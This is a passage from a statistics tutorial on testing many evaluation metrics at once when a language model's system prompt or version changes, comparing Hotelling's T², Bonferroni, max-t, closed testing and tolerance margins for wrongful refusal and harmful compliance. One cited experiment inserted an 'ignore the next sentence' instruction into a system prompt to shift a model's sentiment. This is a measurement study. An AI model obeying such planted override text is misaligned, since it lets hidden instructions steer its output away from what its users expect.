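Suppose the company again has 100 pairs of responses and a correlation of 0.6 between the changes in hedging and vagueness, but this time both t statistics are 2.1. Each p-value is 0.038, so each test rejects at the 5% level. The joint statistic is

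T² = (2.1² + 2.1² − 2 × 0.6 × 2.1 × 2.1) / (1 − 0.6²) = 3.528 / 0.64 = 5.5

This is below the critical value of 6.24, and the p-value is 0.07.

Part of the conflict arises because two uncorrected tests at the 5% level have a combined false-alarm rate above 5%, while the joint test's rate is 5%. The Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off for each t statistic from 1.98 to 2.28. Both t statistics are 2.1, so the corrected separate tests detect no change, in agreement with the joint test.

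The correction doesn't remove every conflict. Let the t statistics be 2.4 for hedging and 1.44 for vagueness:

T² = (2.4² + 1.44² − 2 × 0.6 × 2.4 × 1.44) / 0.64 = 3.686 / 0.64 = 5.76

Hedging is significant after the Bonferroni correction, with a p-value of 0.018 against a cut-off of 0.025, but the joint test does not reject, with a p-value of 0.063. The t statistic for vagueness is exactly 0.6 times the one for hedging, as the correlation predicts, so vagueness adds nothing to T², which equals 2.4², or 5.76. This exceeds the squared Bonferroni cut-off of 5.18 for a separate test, but it is too small for the joint test, which takes the maximum over every weighted sum of the two metrics.

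With a stronger correlation, both metrics can pass the Bonferroni cut-off while the joint test does not reject. If ρ is 0.8 and both t statistics are 2.3, each p-value is 0.024 and T² is 5.88. With 100 pairs and two equal t statistics, this can happen only if the correlation is above about 0.66.

The joint test and the separate tests can disagree without contradicting each other, because a test that fails to reject has not shown that nothing shifted. Both procedures have a 5% false-alarm rate, but they distribute it differently across the possible results. The joint test uses much of it on results where the metrics move against their correlation, so it misses some results where they move together. Running both procedures and reporting whichever one rejects raises the false-alarm rate above 5%.

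### How much data ten metrics need

With ten metrics the differences between the two approaches become larger. The following calculation assumes large samples, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a target power of 80%. Let x be the number of prompts times the squared standardised shift of each metric that shifts:

x = n γ²

The square root of x is roughly the t statistic we would expect for that metric. A smaller x means the test needs fewer prompts to detect the same shift.

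For the joint test, the chi-squared cut-off for ten metrics is 18.3. To exceed it with 80% probability, λ must be 16.2. The remaining step is to express λ in terms of x. Perlman gives formulas for metrics that all have the same correlation ρ with each other, from which the following relations come:

- One of the ten metrics shifts: λ = x (1 + 8ρ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + 9ρ)).
- All ten shift equally in the same direction: λ = 10x / (1 + 9ρ).
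- Five shift up and five shift down by the same amount: λ = 10x / (1 − ρ).

For separate tests, the Bonferroni correction gives each metric a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a cut-off of 2.81. If one metric shifts, its own test has 80% power when

√x = 2.81 + 0.84 = 3.65, so x = 13.3

The 0.84 is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below 80% of the time. If all ten shift and are independent, at least one test must reject with 80% probability. Writing π for the power of each test,

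1 − (1 − π)¹⁰ = 0.80, so π = 0.149

A test with a cut-off of 2.81 has that power when √x is 1.76, so x is 3.1. When the metrics are correlated, we calculate the power numerically. We can split each t statistic into a random part that all ten share and a part of its own. The ten tests are independent once the shared part is fixed, so we can calculate the power for each value of the shared part and average over its distribution to get the overall power.

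| Pattern of shifts in ten metrics | x needed by the joint test | x needed by separate tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one shifts | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Independent, all shift equally | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Correlation 0.5, one shifts | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| Correlation 0.5, all shift equally in the same direction | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Correlation 0.5, five shift up and five down | 0.8 | 3.5 |

Separate tests need less data in the first and fourth rows. The joint test needs less in the other three, and in the last row it needs less than a quarter as much.

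We divide x by γ² to get a number of prompts. In the company's comparison, a standardised shift of 0.2 would be a rise of about 6.5 percentage points in wrongful refusals. If that were the only shift among ten independent metrics, separate tests would need about 333 prompts and the joint test about 406, a modest difference. When many metrics shift, the difference can be much larger, and either test can be the one that needs fewer prompts.

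The second and fourth rows differ only in the correlation. Ten equal shifts are strong combined evidence if the metrics are independent. If the metrics tend to rise and fall together by chance, ten increases are much less surprising, and the joint test needs more than five times as much data. Separate tests also lose power, because correlated tests tend to detect or miss the change together, but they need less than twice as much data.

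These figures apply when the covariance matrix is known almost perfectly. With few prompts, the joint test does worse than the table suggests because it has to estimate 55 variances and covariances. Perlman calculates power for ten metrics with the noncentrality fixed at 18. All of it comes from one metric, which favours separate tests.

| Number of observations | Power of the joint test | Power of one Bonferroni-corrected test on the best metric |
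|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13.4% | 75.6% |
| 22 | 54.8% | 84.9% |
| 41 | 70.7% | 89.0% |
| 121 | 80.1% | 91.4% |

Perlman describes the best metric as one that an oracle has revealed. An evaluator doesn't need the oracle here, because the best metric is among the ten tested and the correction already accounts for testing them all. The case is special because of its pattern of shifts. Only one metric has shifted if the metrics are independent, but with a correlation of 0.5 the other nine have each shifted half as much as the first.

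### The cost of an extra metric

Adding a metric to the joint test never lowers λ, but it raises the cut-off. Perlman and Somesh Das Gupta proved in 1974 that for a fixed λ, the power of Hotelling's test falls strictly with each added metric. An extra metric therefore increases power only if it raises λ enough to offset the higher cut-off. In his later paper, Perlman points out that most methods for choosing variables check only whether λ increases, which does not guarantee more power.

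The size of the cost follows from the same large-sample calculation. This table shows what an evaluator needs for 80% power if one metric shifts and the rest are independent of it and unchanged:

| Number of metrics | x needed by the joint test | x needed by the shifted metric's own test, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 14.9 |

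When there are many metrics, the squared standardised shift needed for detection grows roughly with the square root of their number for the joint test, but only with the logarithm for separate tests with a Bonferroni correction. Adding metrics just in case therefore reduces the joint test's power more, unless the added metrics also shift or are strongly correlated with one that does.

For two metrics, we can combine the table with Perlman's formula. Going from one metric to two raises the required λ from 7.8 to 9.6, or by 23%, so the second metric must contribute at least that much:

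(η − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²) > 0.23

If the correlation is 0.6, the joint test is weaker than a test of the first metric alone when the second metric shifts between about 0.22 and about 0.98 times as much as the first, and stronger outside that range. This comparison assumes that the evaluator knew in advance which single metric to test.

Perlman asks whether a test on a small subset of metrics might often be more powerful than a test on the full set. The question came from a consulting job in which an engineer had measured about 20 physiological variables on about 100 people to compare two product designs. Hotelling's test found a significant difference, but the engineer wanted one or two variables he could interpret. Perlman acknowledges that focusing on such small subsets goes against a century of multivariate theory.

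His exact results show that testing a small subset of the metrics can be more powerful than testing all of them, but they cover very narrow cases. For two metrics, he compares the joint test with the better of the two t-tests, using three observations and a 5% significance level. If the shifts are large and equal, the better t-test is more powerful for every correlation above −0.949. If only one metric shifts, and by very little, the better t-test is more powerful for correlations between −0.855 and 0.855. For three or more metrics, he uses two more observations than metrics. In several special patterns of shift and correlation, a joint test on some pair of metrics is then more powerful than the test on the full set.

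Three observations are an extreme case for the joint test, with a critical value of 798, compared with 18.5 for a squared t statistic. With hundreds of prompts, the critical values are about 6 and 4, respectively. Perlman calls his evidence preliminary, and it can't justify dropping metrics from an evaluation of ordinary size. His calculation for ten metrics shows that the general warning about small samples also applies to such evaluations.

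### The sense in which T-squared is optimal

For normal data with an unknown covariance matrix, Hotelling's test is the *uniformly most powerful invariant test*. This means that, among all tests whose result stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the metrics, it has the highest power against every possible shift.

T² is optimal mainly because the comparison is restricted to invariant tests, whose results don't change when the metrics are re-mixed. Re-mixing can turn a shift in wrongful refusals alone into a shift spread across all ten metrics with the same λ, so an invariant test must have equal power against both. Among tests that treat all directions alike in this way, the most powerful one rejects when T² is large.

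Requiring a test to be invariant to the choice of coordinates is sensible when that choice is arbitrary. Whether a point on a map has moved doesn't depend on which way the axes run, so a test for movement shouldn't either. In his Berkeley paper, Hotelling called the invariance of his statistics "of great significance" for mathematical reasons. Invariance helped him find the statistics' distributions and showed which parameters those distributions depend on.

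The company measures wrongful refusal and harmful compliance separately because they are different failures with different consequences. A mixture such as 0.3 times flattery minus 0.8 times privacy leaks would not be a natural thing to measure, but T² treats every mixture and every named metric equally. If a change to a model is likely to affect one or two named behaviours, a test outside the invariant class that favours the named metrics can have more power than T², as the first row of the ten-metric table shows.

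Even without the restriction, T² is *admissible*, meaning that no other test has at least as much power against every shift and more against some. But Hotelling's test on any fixed subset of the metrics is also admissible, as Perlman notes, so admissibility can't settle the choice. Each of these tests is best against some shifts and worse against others.

The joint test also treats a rise and a fall alike. If an evaluator cares only about deterioration, the test still uses part of its power to detect improvements. Tamhane and Logan (2003), reviewing methods for clinical trials in *Multiple Endpoints*, note that it has less power than tests designed for effects in one direction.

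### Stronger separate tests

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to control the false-alarm rate of separate tests, but a fair comparison with the joint test should use one of the better methods available.

Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate, it compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and reports shifts only for the metrics before it.

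For example, two metrics might have t statistics of 2.4 and 2.1, with p-values of 0.018 and 0.038. Bonferroni compares both p-values with 0.025, so only the first is significant. Holm's method compares the first with 0.025 and then the second with 0.05, so both are significant.

The looser cut-offs do not raise the false-alarm rate. If m₀ of the metrics have not shifted, then before Holm's method wrongly reports the first of them, it can have reported only metrics that really shifted. At least m₀ metrics therefore remained to be tested, so the cut-off was at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that at least one of the m₀ unshifted metrics has a p-value that small is at most 0.05.

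Holm's method never reports fewer metrics than Bonferroni, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. But using Holm's method does not change the comparison with the joint test in the ten-metric table, because its first step is identical to Bonferroni's and the probability of reporting at least one shift is therefore the same.

The *max-t* method does increase that probability. It uses the largest absolute t statistic among the metrics and finds the cut-off from the data instead of dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed a general resampling approach of this kind, and Tamhane and Logan recommend it as a way to take correlations into account without specifying them. In a paired design, one version works as follows:

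1. For each prompt, calculate the list of differences between the two conditions, one per metric.
2. Flip a coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of every difference in that prompt's list.
3. Recalculate all the t statistics and record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed is the cut-off.

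The coin flips remove any average shift. Reversing the signs of a prompt's whole list of differences at once preserves the correlations between metrics. The method assumes that a list of differences and the same list with every sign reversed would be equally likely if the conditions did not differ.

With ten independent metrics, the max-t cut-off is about 2.80, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.81. It falls to 2.72 at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 2.4 at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5, Bonferroni's actual false-alarm rate is about 3.9%, below the 5% allowed. Max-t's lower cut-off brings the rate up to 5%, which reduces the required x from 13.3 to 12.7 when one metric shifts, and from 5.8 to 5.4 when all ten shift in the same direction.

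Separate tests can use correlations too, but max-t uses them only to set the cut-off, while T² also uses them to determine which patterns of change count as unusual. This explains why, when one metric shifts and the correlation is 0.5, max-t improves only slightly on Bonferroni, while the joint test needs just 8.9.

T² searches over all weighted sums of the metrics, while max-t searches over only the ten that put all the weight on a single metric. With 100 prompts, T² needs a weighted sum with a t statistic of about 4.6 to reach significance, compared with about 2.9 for a Bonferroni-corrected test of each metric.

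An evaluator can also test a few chosen combinations of metrics alongside the individual metrics. Suppose the company adds the sum of its ten standardised metrics as an eleventh score. The Bonferroni cut-off rises only from 2.81 to 2.84. If the ten metrics are independent and all shift equally in the same direction, the test on the sum needs an x of 1.35, compared with 1.6 for the joint test. If only one metric shifts, the x needed for its own test rises from 13.3 to 13.5. The sum doesn't help when shifts cancel, as they do in the company's total of wrongful refusals and harmful compliance. The company would have to choose beforehand which metrics to add and which to subtract, for example using refusals minus compliance to detect a general change in caution.

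Tamhane and Logan describe a method that combines the smallest p-value from the separate tests with the p-value of a test that sums the t statistics, and uses resampling to correct for using both. In their simulations, the combination handled different patterns of effects better than either part alone. Its advantage was largest when correlations were low and the effects were similar, and it did only slightly worse elsewhere. They found that correlations between clinical measurements are typically between 0.2 and 0.6.

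For an evaluator who doesn't know which behaviours will change, max-t with one or two sensible sums of metrics added is probably a better default than T² alone. The company can see which metric or sum crossed the cut-off, and the test loses little power when only one metric shifts. T² is preferable mainly when the evaluator suspects that metrics will move against their usual relationship in a combination nobody could name beforehand.

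### What counts as a detection

With more than one test, "power" can mean the probability of detecting the shift in one particular metric, in at least one metric, or in every metric that shifted. The joint test can show only that something has shifted, so the table for ten metrics compares its power with the probability that at least one separate test rejects.

Senn and Bretz (2007), in *Power and sample size when multiple endpoints are considered*, point out that a correction for multiple testing can reduce the power of each test without reducing the power of the whole set. In their analysis of Bonferroni tests with equally correlated outcomes, testing more outcomes does not lower the power of the whole set as long as the correlation is below about 0.75.

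For example, suppose an uncorrected test would detect a shift in a single metric with 80% power. If the company measures ten metrics, each with a standardised shift of that size in the same direction, the Bonferroni correction reduces the power of each test to 50%.

| Correlation between the ten metrics | Probability that at least one test rejects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.75 | 80% |
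| 0.9 | 69% |

The break-even point is a correlation of 0.75, in line with the figure from Senn and Bretz. This result depends on all ten metrics shifting. If only one shifted, its own test would have a 50% chance of detecting the change, and the other nine tests would add only false alarms.

The probability that all ten tests reject is much lower, about 0.1% for independent metrics and 9% at a correlation of 0.5. A company that uses separate tests to decide whether to investigate an update needs only one rejection. To list every behaviour that changed, it would need far more data, and a significant T² would not provide that list either.

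### Separate tests on text from language models

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) used separate tests to detect when a provider has replaced or altered a language model. Its metrics describe style and sentiment rather than safety, but the statistical problem is similar. A developer has many scores for each text and wants to know whether anything has changed.

They asked five of OpenAI's older text-completion models to write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, collecting 22,000 texts from each model. For each text they measured features such as word count, share of long words, use of common verbs, variety of vocabulary, reading ease and sentiment. Several features came from dictionaries that link word choice to psychological traits, such as confidence or analytical thinking. Another was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, here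 GPT-2.

Dima and colleagues compared each feature with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and so can detect changes in spread or shape as well as in the average. They combined the results using the Bonferroni correction and reported a change if any feature passed the stricter cut-off.

Word count was one of the simplest features and one of the best for telling models apart. Common verb use did not distinguish some pairs of models, even with 22,000 texts from each model.

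One experiment changed only the system prompt. The researchers had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with an ordinary prompt. They then added an instruction to ignore the next sentence, which told the model that it was the darkest and saddest of language models. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.584 to 0.420. A version with "brightest and happiest" also lowered it, to 0.480. Both differences had p-values below 10⁻²⁴, although the sample reviews that Dima and colleagues print show no obvious effect. The experiment tested only one metric, so it shows how sensitive an average over thousands of responses can be but does not compare ways of combining metrics.

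Another experiment did make that comparison. The researchers took texts from one model, text-davinci-003, and gradually replaced them with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They then tested neighbouring collections in the series, which differed by a fixed share of their texts. With 11,000 texts in each collection, the percentage of pairs in which each method found a difference was:

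| Method | 10% replaced | 5% replaced | 4% replaced | 3% replaced | 2% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| All features, Bonferroni | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Three features, Fisher's method | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Three features, multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 100 | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that the tests are independent. Dima and colleagues applied it to word count, sentiment and vocabulary, which they described as arguably independent. The multivariate test compared the joint distribution of the same three features, but it was too slow to run for differences of 3% or less.

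Testing all the features instead of word count alone raised the smallest reliably detectable replacement from 3% to 4%. That is a small loss of sensitivity for a test that doesn't require knowing in advance that word count would be the best feature. Doubling the collections to 22,000 texts lowered the smallest replacement that the Bonferroni method reliably detected to 3%, while word count alone detected 2% replacements 84% of the time.

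The sudden drops from 100% to zero suggest that these percentages would not hold in ordinary monitoring. A test at the 5% level should reject about 5 of every 100 pairs even when nothing has changed. At a replacement of 1%, the series contains 100 pairs, but the tests on individual features rejected none of them. This is probably because neighbouring collections shared most of their texts, which removes much of the random variation between them. If a developer collected new texts each time, detection rates would fall gradually, with some missed changes above 4% and some false alarms below it.

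The multivariate test did much worse than the Bonferroni-corrected separate tests, detecting none of the 5% replacements with 11,000 texts and only one in 20 with 22,000. This is the only direct comparison here between joint and separate tests on text from language models, but it provides little evidence about T². The multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is designed to detect any difference between two three-dimensional distributions, whereas Hotelling's test is designed to detect only a shift in the three averages and can therefore have more power to detect one.

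## Which metrics moved, in which direction and by how much

A significant T² shows only that some weighted sum of the metrics has shifted. To decide whether to keep its new system prompt, the company needs to know which behaviours changed, whether they got better or worse, and whether the changes are large enough to matter.

### Why the weights are hard to read

The weights S⁻¹d̄ give the weighted sum of the metrics with the largest t statistic. When metrics are correlated, these weights can be badly misleading about which metrics moved, in which direction and by how much.

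Suppose that hedging rises by 3 standard errors and vagueness by 1, and that the correlation between the two changes is 0.6. Then T² is 10.0, with a p-value of 0.009. With both metrics in units of their standard deviations, the weights on hedging and vagueness are in the ratio 3 to −1. Vagueness has a negative weight even though it rose, so an evaluator cannot infer the direction of a metric's change from the sign of its weight.

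Up to a common factor, the weight of each metric is

weight = (average change − change predicted from the other metrics) / (variance that the other metrics do not explain)

Hedging rose by 3 standard errors, so we would expect vagueness to rise by 1.8. It rose by only 1, so vagueness gets a negative weight. The same formula can give a large weight to a metric that has not changed, and it gives a weight of zero to one that changed exactly as the others predict.

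Strong correlations also make the weights unstable. If two metrics have a correlation of 0.95 and t statistics of 3.0 and 2.8, almost all the weight falls on the first. A fresh sample could easily swap the two t statistics by chance, which would shift almost all the weight to the second.

Some analysts instead calculate the correlation between each metric and the weighted sum. This correlation equals the metric's own t statistic divided by the square root of T², so it ranks the metrics in the same order as separate t-tests would.

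### Intervals for every metric at once

A confidence interval shows both the direction and the size of a shift. But with ten ordinary 95% intervals, as with ten uncorrected tests, the chance of at least one error can be well above 5%. *Simultaneous confidence intervals*, as lecture notes from HKUST define them, are wide enough to keep the chance that any of them misses its true value at 5% or less.

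T² provides one set of such intervals. Since T² is the largest squared t statistic over all weighted sums, its critical value c² limits all of them together. With 95% probability, the interval

aᵀd̄ ± c · √(aᵀSa / n)

contains the true shift in the weighted sum for every possible choice of weights a. Putting all the weight on one metric gives the interval for that metric, which extends c standard errors on each side of the average change.

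Bonferroni intervals use the ordinary t formula with the error rate divided by the number of metrics. In large samples, the two kinds extend this many standard errors on each side:

| Number of metrics | T² intervals | Bonferroni intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 5.60 | 3.02 |

With ten metrics, an evaluator would need 2.3 times as many prompts to make the T² intervals as narrow as the Bonferroni ones. The Bonferroni intervals are also narrower in a worked example with four variables (SAS, 2016).

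T² intervals are wider than Bonferroni intervals because they remain valid for weighted sums chosen after seeing the data. Penn State therefore recommends T² intervals only to people interested in combinations of the variables, and Bonferroni intervals to everyone else. Even for combinations, T² intervals are often wider than necessary. With ten metrics, an evaluator could specify more than 2,600 weighted sums in advance, and Bonferroni intervals for all of them would still be no wider than the T² intervals.

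In the company's comparison of its assistant with and without the new system prompt, wrongful refusals rose by 7 percentage points and harmful compliance fell by 8. The intervals, in percentage points, are:

| Change | T² interval | Bonferroni interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | −1.1 to 15.1 | −0.4 to 14.4 |
| Harmful compliance | −17.2 to 1.2 | −16.4 to 0.4 |

All four intervals include zero, although the joint test was significant (p = 0.01). The T² interval for refusals minus compliance runs from 3 to 27 points, so the company can conclude that the assistant has become more inclined to refuse, but these intervals don't show whether either failure rate has changed individually.

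### Closed testing

*Closed testing*, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976, can do better here. A metric counts as shifted only if every joint test on a set containing it, including the test of that metric alone, rejects at the full 5% level.

With two metrics, closed testing requires three tests. The joint test has a p-value of 0.01, and the separate tests have p-values of 0.034 and 0.032. All three are below 0.05, so the company can conclude that both failure rates have shifted. With the Bonferroni correction or Holm's method, it could not conclude that either rate had shifted.

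No correction for multiple testing is necessary. To wrongly declare a shift in any metric, the procedure must reject the joint hypothesis covering all the metrics that have not shifted. That hypothesis is true, so its test rejects it with a probability of at most 5%, whatever happens in the other tests.

The evaluator can use any valid joint test at each step of closed testing. Tamhane and Logan note that using Bonferroni for every set gives Holm's method. Using T² instead has two weaknesses that Holm's method does not. It sometimes detects a joint shift without identifying which metric moved, as in the hedging and vagueness example, where T² was 16.2 but both separate p-values were 0.075. It can also miss a metric that passes the Bonferroni cut-off, because of Rao's paradox.

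The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of metrics. Ten metrics form 1,023 sets, and each metric belongs to 512 of them. If only one of ten independent metrics has shifted, its t statistic typically has to reach roughly 3.6 for all 512 tests to reject, compared with 2.81 for a Bonferroni correction.

Hothorn and Kropf (2021), in *Closed testing procedures for treatment-versus-control comparisons and multiple correlated endpoints*, measured the difference in simulated clinical trials with two groups of 20 patients and two outcomes. Their joint test was a one-sided sum test instead of T². They compared it with the max-t method. These are the probabilities of detecting at least one effect:

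| Effects | Correlation | Max-t | Closed testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome only | 0.9 | 91% | 45% |
| One outcome only | 0 | 87% | 66% |
| Both outcomes | 0 | 82% | 88% |

Hothorn and Kropf recommend closed testing only when there are a few outcomes, and call it "hopelessly conservative" when each outcome has to pass about ten tests. Their warning is fair for closed tests that use T² or a sum test at every step, but it can't be true of closed testing in general, because Holm's method is a closed test and rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects.

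Closed testing also gives no interval for the size of a shift. An evaluator with ten metrics should probably report Bonferroni or max-t intervals. Adding closed testing is probably worthwhile only when there are two or three metrics.

### Joint tests for deterioration

T² treats a rise and a fall alike, so it can't distinguish a release that makes every metric worse from one that improves them all. Some joint tests detect changes in only one direction. To use them, the evaluator first scores every metric so that a higher number is worse.

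*Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984), by the statistician Peter O'Brien, introduced a simple one. It adds up the t statistics and divides by the standard deviation of that sum:

t_sum = (t₁ + … + t_p) / √(sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

Suppose that hedging and vagueness both rise by 2.1 standard errors and have a correlation of 0.6. The sum statistic is 4.2/√3.2 = 2.35, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. T² misses this change, with a p-value of 0.07.

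Tamhane and Logan show that O'Brien's test works best when every metric gets worse by the same standardised amount and worst when only one does. For ten independent metrics and 80% power, n times the squared standardised shift has to be 0.6 if all ten shift equally and 62 if only one shifts. Two-sided Bonferroni tests need 13.3 when only one shifts. Because O'Brien's test adds the metrics together, improvements cancel deteriorations, so it would miss the rise in wrongful refusals in the company's comparison.

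O'Brien also proposed a version that gives less weight to metrics that are highly correlated with the others, but its weights can be negative. For example, if one metric has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, and those two have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, the first metric gets a weight of −1.67 and the other two get 1.67 each. A deterioration in the first metric would then count as an improvement. Tamhane and Logan recommend the plain sum partly for this reason.

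In *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes*, Lachin (2014) considers one-sided tests for treatments that benefit several outcomes at once. Drug researchers often hope for such a benefit, but a safety evaluator rarely has reason to expect every metric to get worse together.

Michael Perlman's 1969 likelihood ratio test allows the metrics to shift by different amounts. It finds the best-fitting set of non-negative shifts, then measures how much better this set fits the data than no shift. The test statistic's distribution depends on the unknown covariance matrix, so Perlman derived upper and lower bounds for the p-value.

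This test can give very strange results when metrics are highly correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, hedging falls by 0.5 standard errors and vagueness falls by 3. Both metrics have improved. But given the fall in vagueness, we would expect hedging to fall by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 standard errors. The best fit without negative shifts is therefore a rise of 2.2 in hedging and no shift in vagueness. If we treat the covariance matrix as known, the statistic is

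2.2² / (1 − 0.9²) = 25.5

The critical value is about 5, so by this test behaviour has got worse. Perlman and Lang Wu defended likelihood ratio tests in 1999 by arguing that competing tests also have counterintuitive rejection regions. Tamhane and Logan advise against such tests when several metrics move moderately, or a few move strongly, in the opposite direction to the one tested.

Dean Follmann proposed a cruder test, which rejects if T² is significant at the 10% level and the changes add up to a deterioration. It rejects in the example with two rises of 2.1 standard errors. But the sum depends on the units of each metric, so grading vagueness out of 100 instead of 10 could change the result.

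### When nothing is significant

Suppose that after a later update, 100 pairs of responses show a 1-point rise in wrongful refusals with a standard error of 3.3 points, and no test is significant. The 95% interval runs from −5.5 to 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with both no shift and a rise as large as the one the first system prompt seemed to cause.

A company that approves every release without a significant T² can get almost anything approved by testing on too few prompts.

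Researchers often publish claims about language models without first stating how large a difference they would tolerate. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Compression here mostly means storing a model's numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. None of the 16 sources had stated a tolerance in advance, and five gave too little information for any numerical check. Singh calls the claims unsupported by the reported evaluations, but does not call any of them false.

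### A tolerance margin for each metric

To show that a release is acceptable, the company has to reverse the burden of proof. It first sets a *tolerance margin* for each metric, the largest deterioration that it would accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice and requires analysts to fix it before they see the data. The null hypothesis is now that the metric has got worse by at least the margin:

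δⱼ ≥ mⱼ

Here δⱼ is the true shift in metric j, mⱼ is that metric's margin, and higher scores are worse. Rejecting this hypothesis shows *non-inferiority*. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) uses hypotheses of the same form to compare a candidate prediction model with an established one. *Equivalence* also requires evidence that the metric has not improved by more than the margin.

At the 5% level, a metric passes if

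d̄ⱼ + 1.645 · SEⱼ < mⱼ

and the release passes only if every metric does. Some authors use 1.96 instead, which corresponds to a 2.5% level.

This rule is an *intersection-union test*, and it needs no Bonferroni correction, even with many metrics. The error it must control is passing a release in which at least one metric's true shift exceeds its margin. Such a release passes only if that metric's own test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other metrics to pass as well cannot make this error more likely.

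The rule is expensive in power. If a release changes nothing and each of ten independent metrics has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time:

0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

If the metrics have a correlation of 0.5, they all pass about 38% of the time. If they are independent, each one needs a 97.8% chance of passing to give an unchanged release an 80% chance of passing them all, which takes about 2.2 times as many prompts.

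*Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) gives similar figures from simulations with four outcomes and groups of 20. The simulations tested for improvements instead of non-inferiority, but also required every test to succeed. The power for each outcome was between 74% and 82%. All four tests succeeded in 66% of simulations when the correlation was 0.9, and in 39% when it was 0.09.

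For one metric that has not truly shifted, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · s / m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between conditions and m is the margin. For wrongful refusals, with a variance of 0.106, a margin of 3 points requires about 730 prompts. If the metric is one of ten independent metrics and the whole release should have an 80% chance of passing, the figure is about 1,580. The company's 100 prompts would be enough only for a single margin of about 8 points.

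Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. A true deterioration of half the margin does the same, because it halves the distance between the true change and the margin.

For a yes-or-no metric in a paired design, s² is roughly the share of prompts on which the outcome changes. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model to 4 bits per number, using 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but the outcomes differed on 17.7% of the problems. Showing that the accuracies are within 2 points of each other would take 2,730 problems by the formula above.

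The true requirement is higher because the formula gives 80% power for non-inferiority, but Singh applies it to equivalence, where the result has to stay within the margin on both sides. If there is no true difference, the power is only 60%. Reaching 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which raises the requirement to about 3,780 problems.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) used tolerances of a few percentage points to judge changes in safety metrics, including refusals of harmful requests and social bias, in six models stored at lower precision. It did not run a formal equivalence test for every case, and it acknowledges that such a test could reclassify results close to the edge of a tolerance.

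Other studies calculate the margin from the results. For each comparison without a clear effect, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data would satisfy. One replication with 33 observations found a difference of −0.08 standard deviations and could rule out only effects larger than 0.43. The study rightly calls that result inconclusive. A margin chosen this way describes the precision of an experiment, but it can't serve as a pass mark, because every release would pass some margin. (Audits that test repeatedly after release need a tolerance fixed in advance too.)

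A company that also wants to show that a release improves something can require that every metric is non-inferior and that at least one has improved. It tests each requirement at the 5% level, again without a correction between them. In 2001, Daniel Bloch, Tze Leung Lai and Pascale Tubert-Bitter proposed a one-sided form of T² for this purpose. Tamhane and Logan later compared it with other tests in simulations and recommended against using it. They found that it did not control the false-alarm rate, since a worse result on one metric can increase the statistic.

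### A significant shift that does no harm

With enough data, T² will detect shifts that nobody would notice. Suppose the company grades 400,000 pairs of replies instead of 100. On the two scales from 0 to 10, average hedging rises by 0.02 and average vagueness falls by 0.02. The standard deviations are still 2 and the correlation is still 0.6. Each standard error is 2/√400,000 = 0.0032, so the t statistics are 6.3 and −6.3, and

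T² = (40 + 40 + 2 × 0.6 × 40) / (1 − 0.6²) = 200

The p-value is about 10⁻⁴³, but the release would still pass if the company had set a margin of 0.25 on each scale, because the upper limit for the rise in hedging is 0.025. The earlier sample of 100 requests would fail because its average rise was 0.36.

Some experiments on language models are already large enough that even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it tested for equivalence.

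*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compared the performance of 12 language models in the two languages, using 900 matched puzzles per model. Four models had a significant difference between languages, of at most 4.8 percentage points. All 12, including those four, passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, where it was chosen to match the width of the difficulty bands. But the test can't correct a badly chosen margin, and 10 points would be far too wide for harmful compliance. If an assistant helps with 2% of harmful requests, that margin would allow the rate to grow sixfold.

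### Side-effects described in words

All of these methods apply only to metrics that someone has already defined. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a language model propose the differences. Their method works in four steps:

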